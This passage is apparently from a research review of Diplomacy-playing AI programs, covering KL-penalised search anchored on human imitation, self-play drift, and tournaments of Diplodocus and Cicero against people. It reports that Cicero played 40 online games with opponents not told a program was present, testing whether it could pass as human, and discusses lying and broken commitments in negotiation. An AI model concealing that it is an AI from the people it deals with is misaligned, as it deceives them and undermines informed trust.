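where D is the range of possible rewards. The reason is fairly simple. A player who follows the anchor exactly pays no penalty, and departing from it can raise the reward by at most D. A policy whose penalty exceeded D would therefore do worse than the anchor itself, and the search avoids such policies in the long run. (A shorter search adds a term for how far its policies still fall short of the best fixed one.)

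Scores in Diplomacy run from 0 to 1, so D is 1, and the limit on the divergence is 10 nats at λ = 0.1 and 1,000 nats at λ = 0.001. Under a 10-nat limit, the program could always play an action to which the imitation policy gives a probability of about 1 in 22,000. In the example with three actions, the divergence cannot exceed 2.3 nats, because the least likely action has a probability of 0.1 under the imitation policy. The theorem is far too loose to guarantee human-like play at these settings, so the case for piKL-Hedge depends on experiments.

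### What counts as a correct prediction

A turn in Diplomacy contains several orders, so a program's measured accuracy depends heavily on how one counts them. Paquette and colleagues scored their imitation network, DipNet, in three ways on the same games.

| What the network has to predict | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One unit's order, given the person's actual orders for earlier units | 61.3% |
| One unit's order, given the network's own orders for earlier units | 47.5% |
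| All of a player's orders | 23.5% |

Knowing a player's earlier orders helps because the player's units work together. If one army attacks Burgundy, the next is more likely to support it. Support orders are especially hard to predict. When the network relied on its own earlier orders, it correctly predicted 40.3 per cent of support orders for the first unit in its sequence and 32.2 per cent for the sixteenth.

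As in chess, recent history improves prediction. A version of DipNet that received only the current board was 1.0 point less accurate on the first measure in the table and 1.9 points less accurate on the second. Previous orders help show who is allied with whom. Some of the remaining errors may occur because the network never received the messages between players, which about two thirds of the games in the archive allowed.

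Jacob and colleagues also report accuracy for single unit orders, so their figures are not comparable with the percentages for chess and Go.

### Accuracy and strength at different settings

Jacob and colleagues measured accuracy on 226 no-press games kept out of training. To measure strength, they played 700 games between one copy of each program and six copies of the imitation policy, and another 700 with the roles reversed. The last two rows of the table show searches without a penalty: Hedge, which is the penalized method with λ set to zero, and regret matching, which SearchBot uses.

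| Search | Score against six copies of the imitation policy | Score of one imitation policy against six copies of the search |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.1 | 21.1% | 8.3% |
| λ = 0.01 | 44.2% | 2.5% |
| λ = 0.001 | 52.7% | 1.8% |
| λ = 0.0001 | 49.7% | 2.1% |
| λ = 0.00001 | 46.9% | 1.6% |
| Hedge | 46.5% | 1.5% |
| Regret matching | 46.2% | 1.4% |

At λ = 0.1, piKL-Hedge predicts the unit orders of players of all ratings about as accurately as the imitation policy, with about the same negative log-likelihood. Jacob and colleagues describe its score as 1.4 times that of the imitation policy, although its score of 21.1 per cent is nearly 1.5 times the equal share of 14.3 per cent.

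At λ = 0.001, the program is about 6 percentage points more accurate than the unpenalised searches and scores about 6 points higher. A penalty this small matters only when two actions have almost the same value, but such near-ties are probably common in Diplomacy, where many sets of orders differ only in what a distant unit does. Without a penalty, the search does not favour the action people usually play, and small errors in the value network can decide its choice.

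The gain in strength is less certain than it appears from the table. All six opponents are copies of the policy that piKL-Hedge uses as its anchor, so the penalty also helps the program to predict their moves. Jacob and colleagues also ran games with the seven places filled at random from a pool of eight programs, five of them from earlier research. In these games, piKL-Hedge with λ at 0.001 averaged 32.9 per cent and regret matching 31.3 per cent, each with a standard error of 0.7 points, so the lead could be due to chance. The result still suggests that the program becomes more human-like without losing strength.

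No setting in these tests gave both the best predictions and the best play. With λ at 0.1, piKL-Hedge predicted people as well as the imitation policy did, but it played much worse than regret matching. It averaged 15.6 per cent in the pool, compared with 36.8 per cent for regret matching and 10.2 per cent for the imitation policy.

### Why search did not improve prediction

In Diplomacy, Jacob and colleagues found that search was not clearly more accurate than the imitation policy alone at predicting human moves, unlike in chess and Go. They do not establish why.

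One possible explanation is that piKL-Hedge looks only one turn ahead. If people plan an attack over three turns, the search depends on the value network to score a useful preparatory move highly, while the imitation policy may already have learned such moves from human games. Another is that the values depend on the search's predictions for six other players, so an error in predicting an ally can make a sensible supporting order look worthless. The effect may also be too small to detect in 226 games, since even in chess the gains were only 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points.

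Jacob and colleagues found a similar pattern in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The imitation policy predicted 63.6 per cent of human moves, while search without a penalty predicted only 25.3 per cent. Search with a strong penalty was at best slightly more accurate than the imitation policy, and the difference could be due to chance. It still raised the average score of two programs playing together from 8.8 to 15.2 out of 25.

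### Self-play and incompatible conventions

Programs trained by self-play predicted human players' orders much less accurately. DORA, which learned Diplomacy without any human games, predicted 29.1 per cent of unit orders in the test by Jacob and colleagues. A related program, HumanDNVI-NPU, started self-play with networks trained on human games but still predicted only 37.8 per cent, so starting from human play is not enough to keep a program close to it.

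In 2021 Bakhtin and colleagues, who built both DORA and SearchBot, tested how well DORA plays with others. One copy of DORA scored 11.0 per cent against six copies of SearchBot, less than an equal one-seventh share. One copy of SearchBot scored only 1.1 per cent against six copies of DORA. Two versions of DORA that differed only in their random starting points also did poorly against each other. A single copy of the first scored 7.5 per cent against six copies of the second, and a single copy of the second scored 3.2 per cent against six copies of the first.

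These results come from difficulty with cooperation, not poor tactics. In a version of the game with only two players, France and Austria, DORA averaged 78 per cent against top human players, after a statistical correction for luck. Cooperation is harder because two allies who attack a province must agree on which unit moves and which supports it. Either choice works if both players expect it, so each group of players can develop its own conventions. A program that has learned different conventions from its ally's supports moves that the ally does not make.

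This makes human-like play useful in Diplomacy in a way it isn't in chess, where a superhuman program can win with moves no person would consider. But a program can do well against human-like programs without predicting human orders accurately. HumanDNVI-NPU scored 36.3 per cent against six copies of SearchBot, though it predicted fewer than two in five human orders.

### The distance between the anchor and real people

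As with other KL penalties, a program can stay close to the imitation policy and still choose actions that no person would. Suppose the imitation policy gives such an action a probability of 0.001, and the search values it 0.5 higher than all the others. With λ at 0.1, the program plays it 13 per cent of the time but is only 0.51 nats from the imitation policy.

Limiting the search to 30 likely actions would usually exclude an action this rare, so the limit may do more than the penalty to prevent bizarre orders. The limit does not help when the imitation policy assigns a high probability to an action that people rarely choose.

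Gray and colleagues provide evidence of how much an imitation policy can differ from people. They trained one on 46,148 online games, using only the actions of players with above-average ratings. SearchBot scored 52.7 per cent against six copies of this policy but 30.9 per cent, under the same scoring rule, in 116 anonymous games against people. Part of the gap arises because SearchBot assumes that everyone will follow the imitation policy after the current turn, which is true only when its opponents are copies of that policy.

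The imitation policy also has weaknesses that an opponent can learn to exploit. Gray and colleagues trained a network solely to beat six copies of it, and that network scored at least 54 per cent. They also invited the first- and second-placed players from the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention to play 35 games against each type of program. The experts averaged 22.5 per cent against six copies of the imitation policy and 5.7 per cent against six copies of SearchBot, even though they faced SearchBot last and had had more practice by then.

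In their 2022 paper, Bakhtin and colleagues note that imitation policies make blunders that the players they learned from would avoid. When search corrects such a blunder, the program moves away from the anchor and plays more like people. A large λ can therefore preserve mistakes that come from the model rather than from the players.

Cohen and colleagues propose a different kind of anchor to prevent the opposite error, in which the program does something no person would do. Their "pessimistic" imitator gives an action substantial probability only when the evidence strongly supports it. Its probabilities can add up to less than 1, and ideally the program asks a person for help in the remaining cases. They prove that if the imitator is set to be cautious enough, a penalty based on it restrains a program at least as strongly as one based on the person's actual policy.

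They summarise the new rule as "Don't do anything I might never do". However, the imitator may be so cautious that no policy stays close to it, and in the extreme case it gives every action a probability of zero. It may also need human help indefinitely. The anchor in piKL-Hedge is an ordinary imitation policy, so this guarantee does not apply to it.

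## Diplodocus and Cicero against human players

In piKL-Hedge, the imitation policy keeps a single search close to human play. This is harder to do in reinforcement learning, because a program that trains on its own games can move a little further from human play with every update. Early Diplomacy programs that began from an imitation policy drifted in this way and became worse at cooperating. Two later programs, Diplodocus and Cicero, used the imitation policy throughout training to limit this drift, and then played against people.

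### How self-play erodes human conventions

After training DipNet to imitate people, Paquette and colleagues trained a copy further through self-play, rewarding it for gaining supply centres and for the final result. They then counted how often players supported another player's units, and called such a support effective if the attack or defence would have failed without it.

| Players | Share of supports given to another player | Share of those that were effective |
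|---|---|---|
| People, no messages | 14.7% | 7.7% |
| People, private messages | 14.4% | 23.6% |
| DipNet, imitation only | 7.4% | 10.2% |
| DipNet after self-play | 9.1% | 5.3% |

Self-play made DipNet support other players slightly more often, but the share of that support that was useful fell by about half. The versions with and without self-play still had similar skill ratings in a tournament of programs. Even before self-play, the imitation network supported other players only half as often as people do.

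In 2021 Bakhtin and colleagues tracked the drift during training. They began self-play with networks trained on human games, and at several stages they tested one copy of the resulting agent against six copies of SearchBot, whose play is based on human games. In one version, the original network kept proposing the actions that the search considered during training, while in the other, the network being trained proposed them.

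| Training updates | Score with proposals from the human network | Score with proposals from the updated network |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 36.3% | – |
| 100,000 | 34.3% | 20.5% |
| 300,000 | 28.4% | 18.6% |

The standard errors are about 2 points, so the fall from 36.3 to 28.4 per cent is probably real, while the fall from 20.5 to 18.6 could be chance. Keeping the human proposals helped a great deal but did not stop the decline. The proposals limit which actions the search considers, but it can still choose the least human of them.

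### Modelling players with a range of λ values

For Diplodocus, Bakhtin and colleagues replaced the single λ of piKL-Hedge with a range of values, creating DiL-piKL (distributional lambda piKL). Each time the search repeats, every player draws a λ at random, so the search allows for opponents who differ in how carefully they play.

This changes how the search treats large mistakes. Suppose the imitation policy gives two actions equal probability, and one is worth 5 percentage points less of the final score. With λ fixed at 0.01, the search gives the worse action a probability of 0.7 per cent. If the action is 30 points worse, the probability drops to about one in ten trillion, which is unrealistically low for a human player. With λ drawn equally from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, the probability is about 10 per cent for the 5-point mistake and 1 per cent for the 30-point mistake.

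Diplodocus draws from these four values to predict what everyone will do, but it chooses its own orders with λ at 0.0001. Because the other players do not know that it plays this way, the search models them as expecting an ordinary opponent. On the first turn, Diplodocus uses larger values and plays with λ at 0.01, which makes its openings more varied and more humanlike.

The same search also runs during training. In each self-play position, DiL-piKL computes a policy for all seven players. One network learns to propose the actions these policies favour, and another learns to estimate the resulting scores. The anchor remains the original imitation policy throughout. If training updated the anchor too, each small departure from human play would become the starting point for the next, and the penalty would no longer limit the total departure.

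Bakhtin and colleagues trained two versions. During training, Diplodocus-Low drew λ from 0.0001 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-High from 0.01 and 0.1. The researchers tested how accurately the policy networks predicted human orders in about 630 games kept out of training. As training went on, Diplodocus-High scored much better against six human-like programs while its prediction accuracy stayed high. DORA and a similar program that started from human networks, both trained without the penalty, moved away from human play and ended far behind on both measures.

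This is the accuracy of the policy network alone. In a game, Diplodocus searches and then picks its orders using a very small λ, and Jacob and colleagues had found that very small values of λ predict people's moves less well than larger ones. The test therefore shows that Diplodocus-High kept a good model of human players, but not that it plays as they do.

### Two hundred games against people

Bakhtin and colleagues recruited 62 people, from beginners to experts, for a no-press tournament of 200 games. Each game had six people and one program, all anonymous, and four programs played 50 games each. The human players knew that one of their opponents was a program but not which one. They received hourly pay, which gave them less reason to collude.

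| Program | Average score | Standard error | Elo rating in the tournament | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 4 points | 181 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 4 points | 152 | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% | 4 points | 119 | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 3 points | −20 | 32 |

The ranks cover the 43 participants, including the programs, who played at least five games. Both versions of Diplodocus scored clearly above an equal share of 14.3 per cent, while DORA, which learned without human games, did no better than an average participant.

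The person ranked second averaged 25 per cent over 13 games, with a standard error of 6 points, so the tournament cannot show that Diplodocus is better than the best human players. The conditions also varied a little, because a contractor ended many of the first 80 or so games earlier than the rules specified. The programs had trained for those rules.

### BRBot and the mistakes of an imitation policy

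BRBot is the most informative comparison for anyone who wants to use an imitator in place of people. It was trained like Diplodocus, except that in each training game one player had λ set to zero and maximised its score, while the other six followed the imitation policy almost exactly. BRBot therefore learned the best response it could find to six imitators. This would be ideal preparation for playing against the tournament's players if the imitation policy copied them perfectly.

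Bakhtin and colleagues give two reasons why training against a fixed imitation policy is not ideal. The policy plays very bad actions more often than people do, and training against it overfits to its peculiarities. Such errors in imitation can matter even when they barely affect the usual scores.

Suppose people leave a certain supply centre undefended 1 per cent of the time, and the imitation policy does so 5 per cent of the time. The policy's most probable action is still correct, so its accuracy is unaffected, and its expected NLL in this position is only 0.025 nats above the minimum. Now suppose an attack on the centre gains 20 points of the final score if the centre is undefended and loses half a point otherwise. A program trained against the imitation policy learns to attack, because attacking gains an average of 0.5 points against that policy, even though it loses an average of 0.3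 points against people.

Training also makes such errors more common than they are in a test set. Accuracy and NLL are averages over the positions that people reach in their games. A program rewarded for beating an imitator learns to steer towards the positions where the imitator blunders, however rare they are in human games. An error that affects one test position in a thousand could then come up in most of the program's games. The network that Gray and colleagues trained solely to beat their imitation policy may have won partly this way.

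DiL-piKL reduces the problem by making the modelled players favour moves with higher expected scores. If leaving the centre empty costs the defender 10 points on average, a player with λ at 0.1 leaves it empty 1.9 per cent of the time instead of 5, and a player with λ at 0.01 almost never does. Diplodocus-High's training used these two values of λ, and the average rate across them is just under 1 per cent. The correction works only if the value network gives the mistake a lower value. It also can't help where people make a mistake more often than the imitation policy predicts.

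The tournament result fits this explanation but is weak evidence for it. Diplodocus-High led BRBot by 4 points, and the standard error of that difference is nearly 6. If the true lead is 4 points, each program would have to play roughly 400 games for the lead to reach two standard errors. Bakhtin and colleagues write that the results do not clearly separate the two programs.

Games against other programs separate Diplodocus from BRBot much more clearly than games against people. In a varied pool, Diplodocus-Low averaged 29 per cent, Diplodocus-High 28 and BRBot 18, each with a standard error of 1 point. Five of the eight programs in the pool used DiL-piKL, so the pool resembled the opponents Diplodocus had trained against. Its lead over BRBot may therefore be smaller against people.

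Three expert players also reviewed 28 tournament games each, seven by each program, without knowing which program was which. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest program, the most human-like and the one they would most like as an ally, but they disagreed about which version. Two admired Diplodocus-Low's play, and the third called it "very weak".

The experts' comments on BRBot suggest what it learned in training. One described it as "hyperactively trying to coordinate" and noticed that it signalled friendship to every neighbour at once, so the signals gave them no useful information. Another saw it order supports that seemed to invite other players to take its own centres. The imitation policy may respond to a friendly support regardless of who else receives one, in which case BRBot would have learned that signalling friendship to everyone worked. Human players can see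 all the orders, so they can tell when it is doing this.

The experts also noticed habits in Diplodocus that a human ally would find odd. Diplodocus-High kept proposing the same alliance to players who had already refused it, and Diplodocus-Low seemed to reconsider its alliances every turn.

### How Cicero predicts actions from messages

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) extended this approach to the full game, in which players negotiate in private before each turn. Its program, Cicero, combines a planner with a language model that Meta trained further on 12.9 million messages from 40,408 online games.

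Messages are hard to interpret because players may lie or change their minds. An imitation network can learn to predict orders from a conversation, but Bakhtin and colleagues found this brittle on its own because the network may learn accidental links between what people write and what they do. Cicero therefore uses the network's predictions as an anchor and plans each turn as follows.

1. For each opponent, the imitation network reads the board, the recent orders and that opponent's conversation with Cicero. It then gives probabilities for the actions of both players.
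2. DiL-piKL adjusts these probabilities towards actions that benefit the player who takes them. During this search, the other five players follow a policy learned through self-play.
3. Cicero combines its predictions for the six opponents. It gives more weight to combinations of actions that fit together, because opponents may have made agreements in conversations that Cicero cannot see.
4. Cicero chooses the action a with the highest value of u(a) + λ ln τ(a), where u is the expected score, τ is the anchor and λ is 0.003.

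At this setting, an action that people would play a tenth as often as another has to raise the expected score by about 0.7 percentage points to be chosen. Cicero uses larger values of λ for its opponents, so the conversation affects its predictions of their actions more than its own choice.

In one example, Cicero plays France and offers England a truce. If England accepts and asks Cicero to pull back its fleet, Cicero predicts an 85 per cent chance that England will withdraw, and it moves its own forces away. If England replies that it can't trust France, Cicero predicts about a 90 per cent chance of an attack and stays to defend. In a third version, England agrees on condition that France leaves two valuable provinces. Cicero moves its fleet but keeps its armies in place, because leaving would make it too vulnerable. Cicero discounts a promise only to the extent that the other player would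 gain by breaking it, and has no separate system for detecting lies.

### Writing messages that fit a plan

The planner also controls what Cicero writes. Before training the language model, Bakhtin and colleagues labelled every message with the orders that its sender and recipient would most likely give if the conversation stopped there. The model learned to write messages that match such orders. During a game, Cicero gives the model the orders Cicero plans to issue, along with orders for the recipient that would help Cicero and that the recipient might accept. As a result, Cicero is largely honest about its plans for the current turn. Filters remove messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or give away too much.

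Experts rated messages from three versions of the language model in 126 situations, before any filtering.

| Information given to the model | Fits the game | Fits the plan | High quality | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 62% | 76% | 21% | 8.02 |
| Conversation and game state | 84% | 83% | 29% | 7.94 |
| Conversation, game state and planned orders | 87% | 93% | 37% | 7.70 |

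Perplexity fell from 8.02 to 7.70, which reduced the negative log-likelihood by only 0.04 nats per token, yet far fewer messages contradicted the game. Most words in a message depend on grammar and habit, so a model can predict them well and still name the wrong province.

Cicero does not imitate the typical player's messages either. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) write in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that the model receives a player rating from 1 to 5, which they always set to 5, the rating for roughly the top fifth of players. For the first message of a game, they also showed the model examples written by experts.

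### Forty online games

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, with five minutes of negotiation per turn. Its average score was 25.8 per cent. It ranked in the top tenth of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five.

Cicero averaged 25.8 per cent, or 1.8 times an equal share, which is similar to Diplodocus's result in the no-press tournament. The two programs faced different groups of opponents, so the scores do not show whether messages helped. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that Cicero's average was more than double the 12.4 per cent of its 82 opponents, but the scores in each game add up to 100 per cent, so any program that averages 25.8 leaves its six opponents with an average of 12.4.

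The opponents did not know a program was in their game. Brown and colleagues say they wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as human, and expected players to treat a known program differently. In earlier no-press experiments, several people had said they tried to find the program to attack it.

No message during the 40 games suggested that anyone had recognised Cicero as a program. One player voiced a suspicion in a chat after a game, but it did not spread. This is weaker evidence than a test in which players have to guess, like the human-or-bot test of Maia in chess. People who have no reason to suspect a program may blame a strange message on haste or inexperience, and Cicero did sometimes send messages that contradicted its own plans. Bakhtin and colleagues think the short turns helped hide these mistakes.

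### Better at strategy than at persuasion

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tested Cicero with players who knew they might be facing it. They ran 24 games, each with two to four people and with copies of Cicero filling the other places. People filled 69 of the 168 places, and some played more than once. Before each round of negotiation, the players entered their planned orders. They also marked which messages they thought were lies and guessed which opponents were programs.

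Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It held 99 of the 168 places, so it would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally strong. Its advantage is therefore real but smaller than it looks from the number of wins alone. The gap was largest for Austria and Turkey, where Cicero finished with an average of 7.9 and 6.9 centres respectively and people finished with about one in each case. Cicero and people did almost equally well as Italy. Some of these averages are based on very few games. For example, only five people played England.

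Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people can reliably identify Cicero. Players' F-score, which combines the share of their accusations that were correct with the share of programs they found, rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 by the end of the game. But around two thirds of each person's opponents were copies of Cicero. If the score counts Cicero as the target, a player who accused every opponent of being a program would have scored about 0.8. Players may therefore have learned to recognise Cicero, or they may only have come to suspect more of their opponents.

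The evidence on persuasion is stronger. Wongkamjan and colleagues used a program to extract proposed moves from the messages. They counted persuasion as successful if the recipient gave an order that the sender had suggested but the recipient had not originally planned. They counted a commitment as broken if a player agreed to a move but did not order it.

| Sender and recipient | Successful attempts at persuasion | Messages with a broken commitment |
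|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Person to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to person | 10.9% | 0.8% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.6% |

People were about twice as likely to follow another person's suggestion as Cicero's. Part of the difference could come from people distrusting players they suspected were programs, not from the messages. The figures for broken commitments are less certain, because only about half of the cases the program flagged were genuine. Still, they fit Cicero's design, which ties its messages to its actual plans.

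Players nevertheless suspected Cicero of lying more often than people, marking 14.4 per cent of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1 per cent of those from people. By their own account, they also lied to Cicero more, in 273 of about 5,150 messages (5.3 per cent), compared with 45 of about 2,280 messages to people (2.0 per cent). Wongkamjan and colleagues report a wider relative gap, 3.7 against 0.6 per cent, because they divide both counts by all the messages that people sent. Cicero also wrote nearly twice as many messages per place as people did.

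To find out how much Cicero's success depends on talking, Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games between seven copies of it. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. Depending on the game, the messages were Cicero's normal ones, only those about moves, or random messages from old games. The best kind of message added only 0.2 supply centres over random ones (95 per cent interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8.

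These games support the view that Cicero wins mainly through strategy, but they probably understate the value of messages in games with people. Copies of Cicero share the same networks and can often predict one another without talking, while a human ally may need to be told which province to support.

Cicero's planner considers only how messages affect the current turn. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that it does not model how a conversation might change a relationship over the rest of the game. Human players spend much of their time on these longer-term effects, which may be one reason they persuade each other more easily.

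### Language models since Cicero

Newer work on Diplomacy mostly uses general language models, and much of it focuses on winning. *DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a language model to choose orders one unit at a time. The model outperformed Cicero after training on 1.5 per cent as much data. It was trained towards an equilibrium policy, so its strength is not evidence that it plays like a person. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) introduced software that lets ordinary language models play the full game without special training. In its tests, a model with 24 billion parameters could reliably complete games, and larger models played best.

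Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) address imitation more directly in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*. They used a language model to label messages for eight tactics, such as discussing moves, building rapport, apologising and reassuring. They then had three other models write replies in 1,000 situations from human games, and compared how often people and models used each tactic.

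All three models differed noticeably from people. Magistral, the largest at 24 billion parameters, came closest, and a smaller model trained to reason about mathematics and code differed most. Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 18,420 human messages from periods when the player gained supply centres. This brought every model closer to people, especially in rapport, compliments and apologies, but all still differed in how often they shared personal thoughts or offered reassurance.

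The comparison uses average rates, so a model could match the human rate of apologies while apologising at the wrong moments. Li and colleagues also did not have the fine-tuned models play whole games. Their results therefore do not show whether a more human style of negotiation would make people more willing to cooperate with a program, or would close the gap in persuasion between Cicero and human players.
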